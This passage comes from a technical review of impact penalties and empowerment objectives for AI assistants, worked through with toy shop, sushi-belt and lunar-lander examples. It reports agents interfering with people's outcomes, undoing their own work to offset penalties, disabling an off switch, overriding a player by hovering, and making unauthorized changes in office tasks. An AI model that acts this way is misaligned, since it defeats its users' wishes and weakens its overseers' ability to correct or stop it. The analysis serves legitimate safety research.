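Here s is the present state, and s′ is the baseline state that the penalty compares it to. The deviation measure d is the size of the difference between them, and β is a weight the designer sets.

The simpler deviation measure is unreachability, d = 1 − R(s; s′), which depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline and how soon. Relative reachability looks at every state x in the set of all states S:

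d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state x, the measure takes the drop in reachability compared with the baseline, counting any rise as zero, and then averages these drops over all states.

Both penalties are easy to calculate for the shopper with one coin, four keepsakes to choose from and no returns. Her world has five states, one for the coin and one for each keepsake. The baseline is the state in which she still has her coin, and the discount factor γ is 1. Once she owns the glass fish, she can never have the coin again, so the unreachability penalty is 1. From the baseline she could reach all five states, and now she can reach only one, so the relative reachability penalty is 4/5, or 0.8.

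The unreachability penalty is at its maximum after any irreversible act, so it cannot limit waste once a task requires some spending. Suppose a robot carries ten coins and its errand costs one. If a state is just the number of coins left, there are 11 states, from ten coins to none. Spending one coin gives a relative reachability penalty of 1/11, or 0.09, and throwing away the other nine raises it to 0.91. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases, so it gives the robot no reason to keep the other nine coins after paying for the errand.

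Krakovna and colleagues tested this weakness with a box that the agent had to push out of its way. Neither direction was fully reversible, but one permanently trapped the box in a corner. With unreachability, the agent took the shorter route and trapped the box, whatever the baseline. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

### A dish on a conveyor belt

In the restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi forward one square after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can remove the dish on the way by stepping into the dish's square. Removing the dish adds no steps to the agent's route.

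The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state and updates it by trial and error. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, and Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the agent always behaved as they wanted and 0 meant it always took the sushi. For each version of the penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best.

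They also tested a third deviation measure, attainable utility, from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). It replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent does not have but might be given later. The penalty is the average change, across these goals, in how much reward the agent could collect. If there is one goal for each state, and each goal gives reward only the first time the agent reaches its state, attainable utility measures the same things as relative reachability. With other goals, the penalty for a purchase can be very different. If every auxiliary goal were to own a glass fish, the woman could buy one without becoming less able to achieve them.

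When the baseline was the starting state, both relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0. Once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains an uneaten dish. Taking the dish off the belt keeps some of those states reachable. None of the eight weights prevented this, because the agent lost no task reward by interfering.

Unreachability did not have this effect, but only because its penalty was always 1 and so could not influence the agent's choices. The belt moves the dish from its first position whatever the agent does, so the agent can never return to the starting state. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

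These calculations measure only what the agent can reach, and they treat the diner as part of its environment. Her meal therefore counts as a loss of things the agent could do, just as a dish dropped on the floor would. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical because they depend on what one particular agent can attain.

Switching to an inaction or stepwise inaction baseline solved the problem in the restaurant. An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, and a stepwise inaction baseline is the state if it had done nothing instead of its latest action. The person eats the sushi in both baselines, so her meal no longer counts as a loss. All three deviation measures then scored close to 1.

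### When the agent does the spending

Under an inaction baseline, an agent isn't penalized for what people spend themselves, but it is penalized for what it spends on their behalf. If the woman buys the glass fish while a robot stands by, she also buys it in the baseline, so the robot's penalty is zero. If she sends the robot to buy it, she still has her coin in the baseline, so the penalty is 0.8, even though she ends up with the same fish for the same price.

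Krakovna and colleagues recognize this kind of loss in their example of an agent that has to make an omelette. The agent must break eggs, which counts against it just as breaking a vase would. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it, so they use a penalty, which a large enough task reward can outweigh. Making the omelette should earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase should not earn enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

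This works only if the designer chooses the right weights, which depend on the baseline. If β is 10, the robot loses 8 points for buying the fish. With the stepwise baseline it loses them once, because at the next step it would own the fish even if it did nothing. With the ordinary inaction baseline it loses 8 points at every step for as long as the fish remains, or 80 points over ten steps. A reward of 20 would be enough for the purchase with the stepwise baseline but far too little with the inaction baseline.

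In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earns the agent 1 point and ends the episode. This is an extreme case, because the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal afterwards. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing, then multiply the result by a weight λ. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore exactly λ, which leaves the agent with 1 − λ, or 0.33 at their usual setting of λ = 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task.

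### Gains, refunds and returns

The helper in the hut had a reason to bring the woman more sticks because each one raised its score. A penalty on losses gives no such reason, because it can't fall below zero and, with an inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing already has a penalty of zero. A fourth stick would not improve its score. The agent may still have a reason to replace what it has used. With the ordinary inaction baseline, buying new eggs after making the omelette would lower the penalty at every later step. With the stepwise baseline, the agent has already been penalized for breaking the eggs, and replacing them would not undo that penalty.

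Attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues define it, penalizes gains as well as losses. They include gains because an agent facing shutdown can attain almost nothing if it does nothing, so disabling its off switch counts purely as a gain. In Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test, agents with an inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses disabled the switch, while those with a penalty on changes in either direction left it alone. But penalizing changes in either direction also discourages useful work. A robot that saved the woman's sticks from a flood would be penalized, because she would have lost them without the robot.

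In a deterministic world that changes only when the agent acts, penalizing gains makes no difference if γ is 1, because, as shown earlier, no action can add to what the agent can reach without a time limit. Gains appear when the agent prevents a loss that would otherwise happen, as with the flood, or when discounting makes it matter how soon the agent can reach a state. With a γ of 0.9, buying the fish gives a relative reachability penalty of 0.74 if only losses count and 0.76 if gains count too. The difference comes from the fish, which was one step away before the purchase and is now in hand.

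Discounting also penalizes spending that the shopper can undo. Suppose the shop takes keepsakes back for the full coin. With a γ of 1, buying the fish then causes no loss of reachability. With a γ of 0.9, the coin is one step away after the purchase, so its reachability falls from 1 to 0.9. Each of the other three keepsakes is two steps away instead of one, so its reachability falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The average loss over the five states is 0.074. With a γ of 0.99, the discount factor in the experiments, it is about 0.008.

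Even a small recurring penalty can lead a robot to undo its own work. If the robot earns a one-off reward for buying the fish and the baseline is ordinary inaction, it can stop the penalty by collecting the reward and then returning the fish. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They found it in a test where an agent earned points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it could fall and break. With discounted relative reachability and the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, it left the vase safely off the belt.

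### Rewarding what the agent could do next

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) started again from a reason to care about side effects: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They added a reward for being able to carry out a future task, and made every state equally likely to be the goal of that task. A goal that would take the agent n steps to reach contributes γⁿ. The total is an average of reachabilities, so this agent, like one that maximizes empowerment, gets more reward when it can reach more states.

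It also takes the sushi. The paper explains why with a world of just two states, which we can think of as a dish that is either uneaten or eaten. If the agent does nothing, someone eats the dish, and this is permanent. If the agent keeps the dish uneaten, it can still carry out either future task, although the one that needs an eaten dish takes a step longer. Let F(uneaten) and F(eaten) be the probabilities of the two tasks. The agent has a reason to interfere whenever

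F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) · F(eaten)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent lets the person eat the dish only if a task that needs it eaten is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs it uneaten. When all tasks are equally likely, the agent always interferes.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state and pursues the same future task. The real agent receives the reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the reward is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The real agent therefore gains nothing by being able to do more than it could have by default. In an environment without randomness, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that an agent with no other task can do no better than follow the baseline.

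In a new version of the sushi test, the agent without a baseline interfered once per episode on average, and the agent with one never did. When the rewards were estimated by a neural network rather than calculated exactly, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05. The method also worked when a task required the agent to use something up. In one puzzle, the agent had to collect coins, which disappeared permanently once taken. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state lost that reward as soon as it took a coin, and then pushed boxes where it could not recover them. In the version with two boxes, an agent given the exact future-task reward collected the coins and went around the boxes.

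The proof does not cover environments that involve chance. Suppose the diner is hungry on nine evenings out of ten. An agent that compares each evening with the average would sometimes be penalized for a meal it did not influence. It should instead compare the result of its actions with what would otherwise have happened that same evening. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where a programmer can run the same evening twice.

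### Trying the same repair on empowerment

In both papers, Krakovna and colleagues write that maximizing empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but also encourage interference. They did not see how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids the second effect. In the hut example, we can give the helper an inaction baseline. The woman is about to burn one of her three sticks. She will have 3.32 bits of empowerment if the helper stays idle and 4.32 bits if it persuades her to save the stick.

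Simply subtracting the baseline doesn't change how the helper's actions rank. Persuading her now scores 4.32 − 3.32 = 1 bit, and staying idle scores zero. The baseline depends only on what would have happened without the helper, so the same number is subtracted from the score of every action.

A penalty for falling below the baseline, with no reward for exceeding it, works better. Neither persuading her nor leaving her alone is penalized, so the helper no longer has a reason to stop her from lighting the fire. But it also has no reason to bring her sticks. The penalty can restrict an agent that has some other goal, but on its own it gives a helper no reason to act.

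Krakovna and colleagues also point out a gap in the restriction. If an agent destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place, its empowerment might stay the same, as the man's did when he swapped his bicycle for a kayak. In the hut example, the numbers match exactly. If the helper hides the matches before the woman can light her fire, she has 10 possible outcomes, as many as she would have had after lighting it, so the helper receives no penalty.

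Those two sets of 10 outcomes don't overlap, because without matches the sticks, baskets and rakes in the hut always add up to three, while after a fire they add up to two at most. Relative reachability, applied to what the woman can reach, would therefore count as lost all 10 outcomes she could otherwise have reached. There are 20 possible combinations with up to three sticks, so the penalty would be 0.5. The measure would still give the helper no reason to bring her anything, and if she were ill in bed and asked the helper to light the fire, it would face the same penalty for doing so.

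### From gridworlds to office software

These experiments are now six to eight years old, and the exact form of relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that attainable utility also worked in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules.

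The choice of baseline remained a problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that doing nothing can be disastrous, for instance when the agent is driving a car on a motorway. Similarly, if someone relies on a helper for meals and it does nothing, she goes hungry. The paper also treats offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its earlier actions, as an unsolved problem because it can be desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. More fundamentally, the paper argues that the size of a change does not show whether it is good or bad, so a designer still has to supply some information about value.

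*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives attainable utility a much stronger role. It proves guarantees for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown, and it ranks several safety goals above the agent's task. One of these goals is a version of the attainable-utility penalty for agents that cannot observe everything, weighted so heavily that no task reward can outweigh a penalty above a certain size. That weight makes sense for the auxiliary goals Nayebi suggests, such as a working off switch or a power supply. But if a designer included a goal that needed unbroken eggs, and the penalty for breaking them were large enough, the agent would never make the omelette.

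*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of current AI assistants, defines side effects by permission instead. Each of its 201 office tasks lists the changes the user has authorized, and any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as collateral damage. Across 2,211 runs with 11 language models, 15.2% included an unauthorized change. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before acting. A policy of asking for confirmation cut the rate by 52% to 71% in three models, but they also completed fewer tasks.

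By this standard, an assistant sent to buy a glass fish does nothing wrong by spending the coin, even though the coin is gone for good. It would be at fault for buying a second fish, even if the shop would take it back. The tasks covered email, calendars and support tickets, so they did not test spending directly. The score also records only whether a change was authorized and whether outsiders could see it, so it would not distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred.

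A second alternative looks at what happens to the person. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, trained small neural networks in a simulated world where people become thirsty and ask for water. Giving clean water to the person who asked gets the top grade of 1, even though this uses up the water. Missing the deadline gets 0.2, and giving anyone poisoned water gets 0. Later options matter only when they affect whether someone will come to harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the network has to replace it at once, because any delay would leave too little time to serve the person safely.

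The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, but Balogh had to specify beforehand which events count as harm, which a general penalty on lost reachability was meant to make unnecessary. The networks also evaluated each situation from a short description that included the state of the water and the time left. Balogh shows that such a description can be insufficient when the supply is finite, because whether to hand over a glass may then depend on how much is left for the next person.

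## Assistants trained on human empowerment, and the lander that would not land

The penalties in the sushi restaurant were meant to limit what an agent took away while it did some other job. A separate line of work rewards an agent for increasing what a person can do. In 2020, Du and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to make this work with real people. Their assistant's reward had two parts:

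R = R_task + c · E(person)

R_task covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, E(person) estimates the person's empowerment, and the designer sets the weight c.

### A co-pilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues tested this with Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to set a small craft down between two flags. Most people find it very hard. The player shared the controls with a co-pilot that received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. The co-pilot replaced the player's input only when it rated that input worse than the best action by more than a set margin.

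The program simulated ten random flights from each state and used the variance of their final positions as the bonus, because exact empowerment would have taken too long to compute during a live game.

The bonus helped most of the simulated pilots. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with an ordinary co-pilot and 30.7% with a co-pilot trained on the bonus. For a pilot that usually repeated its last action, the bonus made almost no difference (38.4% without it and 37.3% with it). For a pilot that never touched the controls, the bonus raised the landing rate from 5.9% to 9.7%. This pilot had no influence to increase, so the improvement must have come from a steadier craft.

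Twenty people then played 50 games with each co-pilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed in 17% of games with the ordinary co-pilot and 33% with the other one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the other one made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with it too, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant once Du and colleagues allowed for the number of questions. Some players said the craft was more stable but they had less control over the side thrusters.

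### Why the co-pilot hovered

For these results, Du and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which was the best of the values between 0.00001 and 10 that they tried with simulated pilots. Higher weights made the co-pilot do more to keep the craft stable. When the weight was too high, the co-pilot overrode the player and hovered. Zhao cited this behaviour in the forum exchange with Cannell.

Du and colleagues attribute the hovering to too much emphasis on stability, but the rules of the game suggest a more specific reason. Ten random flights that start in mid-air can end in ten different places. Once the craft comes to rest on the ground, the game ends and the co-pilot collects no more bonuses. Landing is like buying the glass fish because it gives the player what they wanted but leaves only one outcome.

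The lander has infinite fuel, according to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the reference page for the game's current version. The player loses 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires, so hovering lowers the score but does not deplete the fuel. A player who lands gives up freedom of movement but no material resource.

The weight on the bonus affects whether the co-pilot lands. Suppose a safe landing earns 100 points and the co-pilot's discount factor is 0.99. Delaying the landing by one step then reduces its value to 99 points. If the bonus for that step, minus the engine penalty, is less than 1 point, the co-pilot does better to land. If it is more than 1 point, the co-pilot does better to stay in the air, and the same comparison applies at the next step. The co-pilot's inputs did not include a clock, so it could not plan to land just before time ran out and, like the shopper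 with a moving window, always had a reason to wait.

On one reading, the designers of a short game only need to avoid giving the empowerment bonus too much weight. The 20 players benefited because steadying the craft and landing it require the same actions during most of the descent, and the task reward could outweigh the bonus at the end.

The other reading is that the objective is at fault, because the bonus counts against landing at any weight. With a bonus of 0.1 points per step, the co-pilot in the calculation lands if its discount factor is 0.99 but hovers if it is above 0.999. A designer who found a good weight for one game would have to find another for a longer game or a co-pilot with a higher discount factor. The task reward also already included the player's goal of landing. Without that reward, a co-pilot rewarded only with the bonus would have no reason to land.

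The crude estimate of empowerment may also help explain why the craft did not land. It uses random flights to measure where the craft could go, so the bonus stays high even when the co-pilot ignores the player completely. An exact calculation that included the co-pilot's real policy would remove the reason to override every command. But the co-pilot could still let the player steer freely and block only the touchdown, just as the helper in the hut hid only the matches.

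Changing how the game ends would help to separate these explanations. If play continued after a landing and the craft could take off again, landing would remove few options, just as a purchase does when the shop gives full refunds. If a co-pilot with a high weight landed in this version but hovered in the original, the loss of options would be the likely cause. If it hovered in both, the crude estimate would be a better explanation. A second test could keep the weight fixed and raise the discount factor to see whether hovering begins at the calculated value.

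Du and colleagues' main results compare a weight of 0.001 with no bonus, so they cannot settle the matter. But the structure of the reward supports part of the second reading. As long as landing ends the game, the bonus cannot favour landing, even if a designer makes it too weak to prevent it.

### Rewarding the choices a person makes

The lander's bonus counted possible flights whether or not the player would ever have flown them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead trains an assistant on effective empowerment, the influence that the person's actual behaviour has on later states. The assistant maximizes the expected value of

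Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s₊ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, and s₊ is the state at a random later time. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead that time tends to be and how much less each later step counts.

To estimate this, the program trains neural networks to predict later states with and without the person's action as input. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first prediction to the second. If a full pot is four times as likely given that a cook picked up an onion, it contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits, to the reward.

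The shop with one coin and four lasting keepsakes shows what this changes. If the shopper picks each keepsake with equal probability, her purchase conveys 2 bits, and if she never buys anything, her actions convey none. The table adds up the scores over all future steps with a γ of 0.9, assuming that the later state always comes after her action:

| What the shopper does | Potential empowerment, total | Effective empowerment, total |
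|---|---|---|
| Buys a random keepsake at once | 2.32 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Waits one step, then buys a random keepsake | 4.41 bits | 1.80 bits |
| Always buys the glass fish at once | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Never buys anything | 23.22 bits | 0 bits |

Under potential empowerment, a helper receives 2.32 bits of reward for every step the coin stays unspent, so it does best if she never spends it. Effective empowerment fixes this worst case of hoarding, because an option she never uses adds nothing to the reward. As in the hut, a helper has no reason to turn her into a saver, and because of the discount, it does better if she buys her keepsake today than tomorrow.

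The two measures can also disagree when there is nothing to save. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In each state, a simulated person could take one of eight actions and end up with one of five outcomes. She always chose the action most likely to produce the outcome she wanted. In 57.8% of the environments, the state with the most potential empowerment was also the one where her actual choices had the most influence. In the rest, a helper choosing a state for her would have picked a different state under each measure.

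### What the change leaves unrepaired

The woman who always buys the glass fish gets what she wants but scores zero. If she buys the fish on 97 visits out of 100 and each of the other keepsakes once, her choice conveys only 0.24 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that whenever a person's goal is known and she pursues it in a fully predictable way, her actions convey no further information. Maximizing the measure requires randomness, which people who know what they want tend to avoid.

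The result depends on whose behaviour the designer measures. Suppose the shop has many customers who each know exactly what they want, and a quarter of them want each keepsake. To an assistant that cannot tell the customers apart, their purchases look as varied as random picks and convey 2 bits. An assistant that learns from one customer with steady tastes finds almost nothing to increase.

A high score does not mean that people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a device with two possible goals that, 90% of the time, delivers the one its user is pursuing. They then swap its outputs, so that pursuing one goal can only produce the other. In both cases, an observer can learn 0.9 bits about the user's goal from the outcome, but the user of the swapped device never succeeds. Similarly, an assistant in the shop could follow a fixed rule that gave each customer the wrong keepsake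 and still score 2 bits.

The measure also gives little value to consumption. Suppose the shop sells four one-coin meals instead of keepsakes, and the woman picks one at random. If the meals have left no trace by the later time, the state is the same whichever she ate, and her choice counts for 0 bits. If each meal is visible for exactly one step, the random later time falls on that step with a probability of 0.1 when γ is 0.9, so her choice counts for a tenth of 2 bits, or 0.2. With a more far-sighted assistant, whose γ is 0.99, it counts for only 0.02 bits. The choice of keepsake still counts for 2 bits.

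A larger store of coins still scores higher, as long as the person will use it. If the woman spends one coin at every step on a random keepsake, her total is 2 bits with one coin, 3.8 with two and 5.42 with three. A helper would therefore be rewarded for bringing her more coins and for steering how she spends them. Suppose she has one coin left and the shop sells both meals and keepsakes. Dinner tonight would score at most 0.2 bits, while a random keepsake tomorrow would score 1.8. The helper is no longer rewarded for getting her to keep the coin forever, but it would be rewarded more if she skipped dinner and bought a keepsake.

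The change might not have made the co-pilot land either, because a player who steers left or right unpredictably adds to the score at every step until the lander lands. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that this kind of conflict between empowerment and what people want is perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment. Its example is a family that has far fewer choices of holiday after having a child, though nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having the child.

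### Kitchens and goals that come back

The experiments in that paper do not test this conflict. In Du and colleagues' gridworld with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the old one but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, the new method did much better, while the old one did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The researchers also tested the assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The cook was a program trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with the new assistant, 69.3 with a random one and 5.1 with Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to follow the cook's lead without knowing the cook's plan. It waited until the cook had put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Cooking uses up onions,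 but the cook has no reason to save one for later, so saving and helping do not conflict.

Yang and colleagues have since trained assistants on a user's effective empowerment in many more gridworlds. When the user reaches a goal, a new one appears in another open square. Unlike landing, which ended the player's options, reaching a goal never ends the user's, so an assistant has no reason to prevent it.

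In the revised version of Yang and colleagues' study, the share of layouts in which a bystander lost influence reached 96%, up from 56% in the earlier version. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. They also describe, but did not simulate, a practical case that does involve something scarce, in which an assistant keeps reserving meeting rooms for a manager until colleagues cannot find one.

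A search for other assistants from 2026 found none that researchers had trained on a person's empowerment and tested with a limited store.

### Completing only the predictable part of a program

The most realistic test so far involves programmers. Ellis and colleagues (2025) reasoned that someone typing routine code has little influence over how the program turns out, because anyone could have predicted the text. If an assistant writes the predictable text and then stops, the programmer's next keystroke is a real decision.

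The training examples came from finished programs, each cut at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of the text that followed, and the assistant learned to produce the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stayed above 2^(−η), which is about 80% when η is 0.32. If the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 95%, 95% and 90%, their product is 81%, and the assistant learns to write all three. If the fourth has a probability of 50%, the assistant learns to stop before it. The method needs no ratings from programmers.

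Eighteen people tried the trained assistant and an untrained version of the same model, which was limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. For this study, η was 4, which lowered the threshold to about 6%. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also interrupted less often, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, each about half as long on average.

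People may have liked the assistant just because it suggested less. The comparison with real programmers cannot rule this out, since it included only one other assistant. But in tests with a simulated programmer, the trained assistant led to more correct programs than versions with fixed or random suggestion lengths, so choosing where to end a suggestion seems to matter as well.

None of this shows whether such an assistant would hoard, because the state in the study is the text of the program, and writing one line does not reduce how many more can be written. A programmer can also delete a bad suggestion and carry on. Finishing the program ends all further choices, as landing does, but only the programmer can decide to finish, and the assistant gets no reward for delaying that decision.

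The training method would also ignore a saved resource if there were one, because Ellis and colleagues set the discount factor to zero. Their calculation therefore covers only the programmer's next action, not what the resource might allow later. To test for hoarding, researchers could give programmers a small budget of paid test runs, train the assistant on a longer horizon, and record whether it discouraged people from running tests they wanted to run.

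## Measures that average over possible goals

The assistants in kitchens and code editors earned reward for a person's influence over what happened next, whatever she wanted to happen. Other researchers measure power by taking many goals a person might have, working out how well she could achieve each one, and combining the results into one score. The diner's score still falls when she pays, even though she got what she wanted. The shop with one coin, four keepsakes and no returns shows why. Buying the glass fish there lowers a woman's empowerment from 2.32 bits to zero.

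### The best she could do, averaged over rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines a measure called POWER. A reward function R gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. V_R(s) is the largest discounted total the agent could collect from state s onwards. POWER averages this over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

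The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each of the five states in the shop has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. While the woman still has her coin, she can move to whichever state is best and stay there. The highest of five such draws averages 5/6, so her POWER is 5/6 at any discount factor. Once she owns the fish, she can only keep it, so her POWER is the average of a single draw, which is 1/2.

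A woman who chose the fish because she liked it best has not suffered that drop. What she takes home is worth 5/6 on average, exactly what the coin was worth to her beforehand. The formula gives 1/2 because it draws a new reward for the fish after the purchase, as if she had picked it blindfold:

- Before buying: average of the highest R = 5/6
- After buying, with new rewards: average of R(fish) = 1/2
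- After buying, given that the fish was her favourite: average of R(fish) = 5/6

The missing term is the worth of the fish to the woman who chose it.

A meal counts for less than a keepsake in this measure. Suppose the shop sells four different one-coin meals, each of which lasts one step and leaves no trace. The formula subtracts the reward for her present state, so the meal adds nothing while she eats it, and it adds nothing afterwards because it is over. With a discount factor near 1, her POWER is about 2/3 before she orders and 1/2 once she starts eating. The 2/3 is the average of the better of two draws, one for keeping a coin for good and one for having an empty purse for good, and the four meals add almost nothing to it.

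The size of the loss depends on which reward functions are included in the average. If they all reward only owning the fish, POWER is 1 both before and after she buys it. The loss also depends on whether she can return the fish. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. If the shop gives full refunds, buying the fish therefore changes her POWER by no more than 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

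Averaging over rewards makes sense while a person's goal is still unknown. Turner describes a game in which an AI does not know its objective at first and a human states it later. Until then, the AI does best to maximize its average performance over the plausible objectives. An assistant holding the woman's coin should keep it until she names a keepsake, and then buy that keepsake. The definition of POWER includes no step where she names one, so it still averages over rewards after the purchase.

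Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks at the same gap from the agent's side. If an agent's goals are known, each point in a decision tree is worth as much as the best prospect the agent can still choose from there, so a woman who wants the fish most is exactly as well off after buying it as before. Tarsney shows that if her goals are unknown, power cannot always rank her options. In the shop, power ranks the coin above every keepsake, since the coin's owner could have any of them, and this gives her a reason not to buy. But power cannot rank the fish against a music box, so it doesn't help her decide what to buy.

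### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham intended their measure of human power for AI systems that assist people, so it has more parts. A goal g is a set of states in which a person would have what she wants. Her capability for that goal is

C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g
C_g(s) = γ × expected value of C_g(s′) if it is not

Here s′ is the next state, and the capability is 0 if the world ends before she reaches the goal. C_g is therefore the probability that she would attain g if she tried, discounted for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people really behave when they pursue a goal, including their mistakes, and it includes what the robot will do. Her individual power combines these capabilities:

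I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

The reliability parameter ζ, an exponent that must be above 1, makes two certain options count for more than several doubtful ones. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham compare a choice between two sure outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, which have four possible outcomes in total, each with probability ½. With ζ at 2, the sure outcomes give 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit, while the coin tosses give 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits.

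In the shop example, each of the five states is one goal, γ is 0.9 and ζ is 2. The woman with a coin has already attained the goal of having a coin, which counts as 1. Each of the four keepsakes is one step away and counts as 0.9², or 0.81. Her power is log₂(1 + 4 × 0.81), or 2.08 bits. After she buys the fish, the only goal she can reach is owning it, which counts as 1, so her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

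Unlike empowerment, this formula gives some credit for an attained goal, but very little. Having the fish counts as 1 and being able to get it at the next step counts as 0.81, so the purchase adds 0.19. With a γ of 0.99, it would add 0.02. The credit is also the same for every goal. Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from axioms. One of these, neutrality, requires power to depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, so a fish the woman has wanted since childhood must count the same as one she dislikes.

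The list of goals matters as much as the formula. A goal can be broad, such as owning something made of glass, and one purchase can satisfy several broad goals. Suppose the list contains every combination of the five states, which makes 31 goals. Before buying, she has attained the 16 that include having a coin and could attain the other 15 in one step, which gives a score of 4.82 bits. Afterwards she has attained the 16 that include owning the fish and cannot reach the rest, which gives 4 bits. With this list, the purchase lowers her score by 0.82 bits instead of 2.08, although nothing in the shop has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list with many variants of some goals could distort the score, and they offer a version that takes its goals directly from the states of the world.

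More options do not always raise this score, because people with many options make more mistakes. Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot maximizing the score would offer a limited number of choices to a person who picks imperfectly from a menu. If she is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the thing she wants as any particular alternative, and ζ is 2, the best menu has six items, and she gets what she wants about 60% of the time. A robot that maximized her empowerment would keep adding items. Even with this limit, having six unused options scores higher than having one wish satisfied.

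### What a robot would do about the loss

A low score after a purchase matters only if it gives the robot a reason to interfere. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to remove obstacles, follow instructions and get out of the way, and the structure of their measure supports much of that expectation. For example, if the robot blocked every purchase, the woman's capability for each keepsake would be zero at once.

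Making commitments leads the robot to obey. The 2026 paper proves that if a robot can bind itself in advance, and the person is fully rational, committing to its best plan is at least as good as keeping the plan to itself, because she can act more effectively when she knows how the robot will respond. Suppose the woman is ill in bed and the robot does her shopping. She has a capability for all four keepsakes if it promises to buy whichever one she names, but for only one if it makes the choice itself. The robot therefore gains by promising, even though carrying out her order will reduce her power to zero. A robot that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to promise anything, because its objective contains no model of what she believes.

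How the robot weighs later moments decides whether it would also stall. Heitzig and Potham first combine everyone's power at one moment, and then combine the moments:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I), summed over people
L = −log₂ of the expected value of Σ γᵗ 2^(−η P at step t), summed over time

P is present aggregate power and L is long-term power, given here with a further parameter for uncertainty set to 1. L uses the robot's own discount factor. The parameter ξ sets the robot's aversion to inequality between people, and η sets its aversion to inequality between moments.

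The table shows the whole calculation for one woman in the shop, with ξ and η set to 1 and both discount factors set to 0.9. The calculation assumes that the robot controls the shop door and fixes its plan in advance. It also assumes that the woman buys a keepsake as soon as she can, except in the last row. Higher scores are better, even when they are negative.

| What happens | Her power at the start | Long-term power L |
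|---|---|---|
| The shop is open | 2.08 bits | −3.21 |
| The robot shuts it for one step | 1.86 bits | −3.10 |
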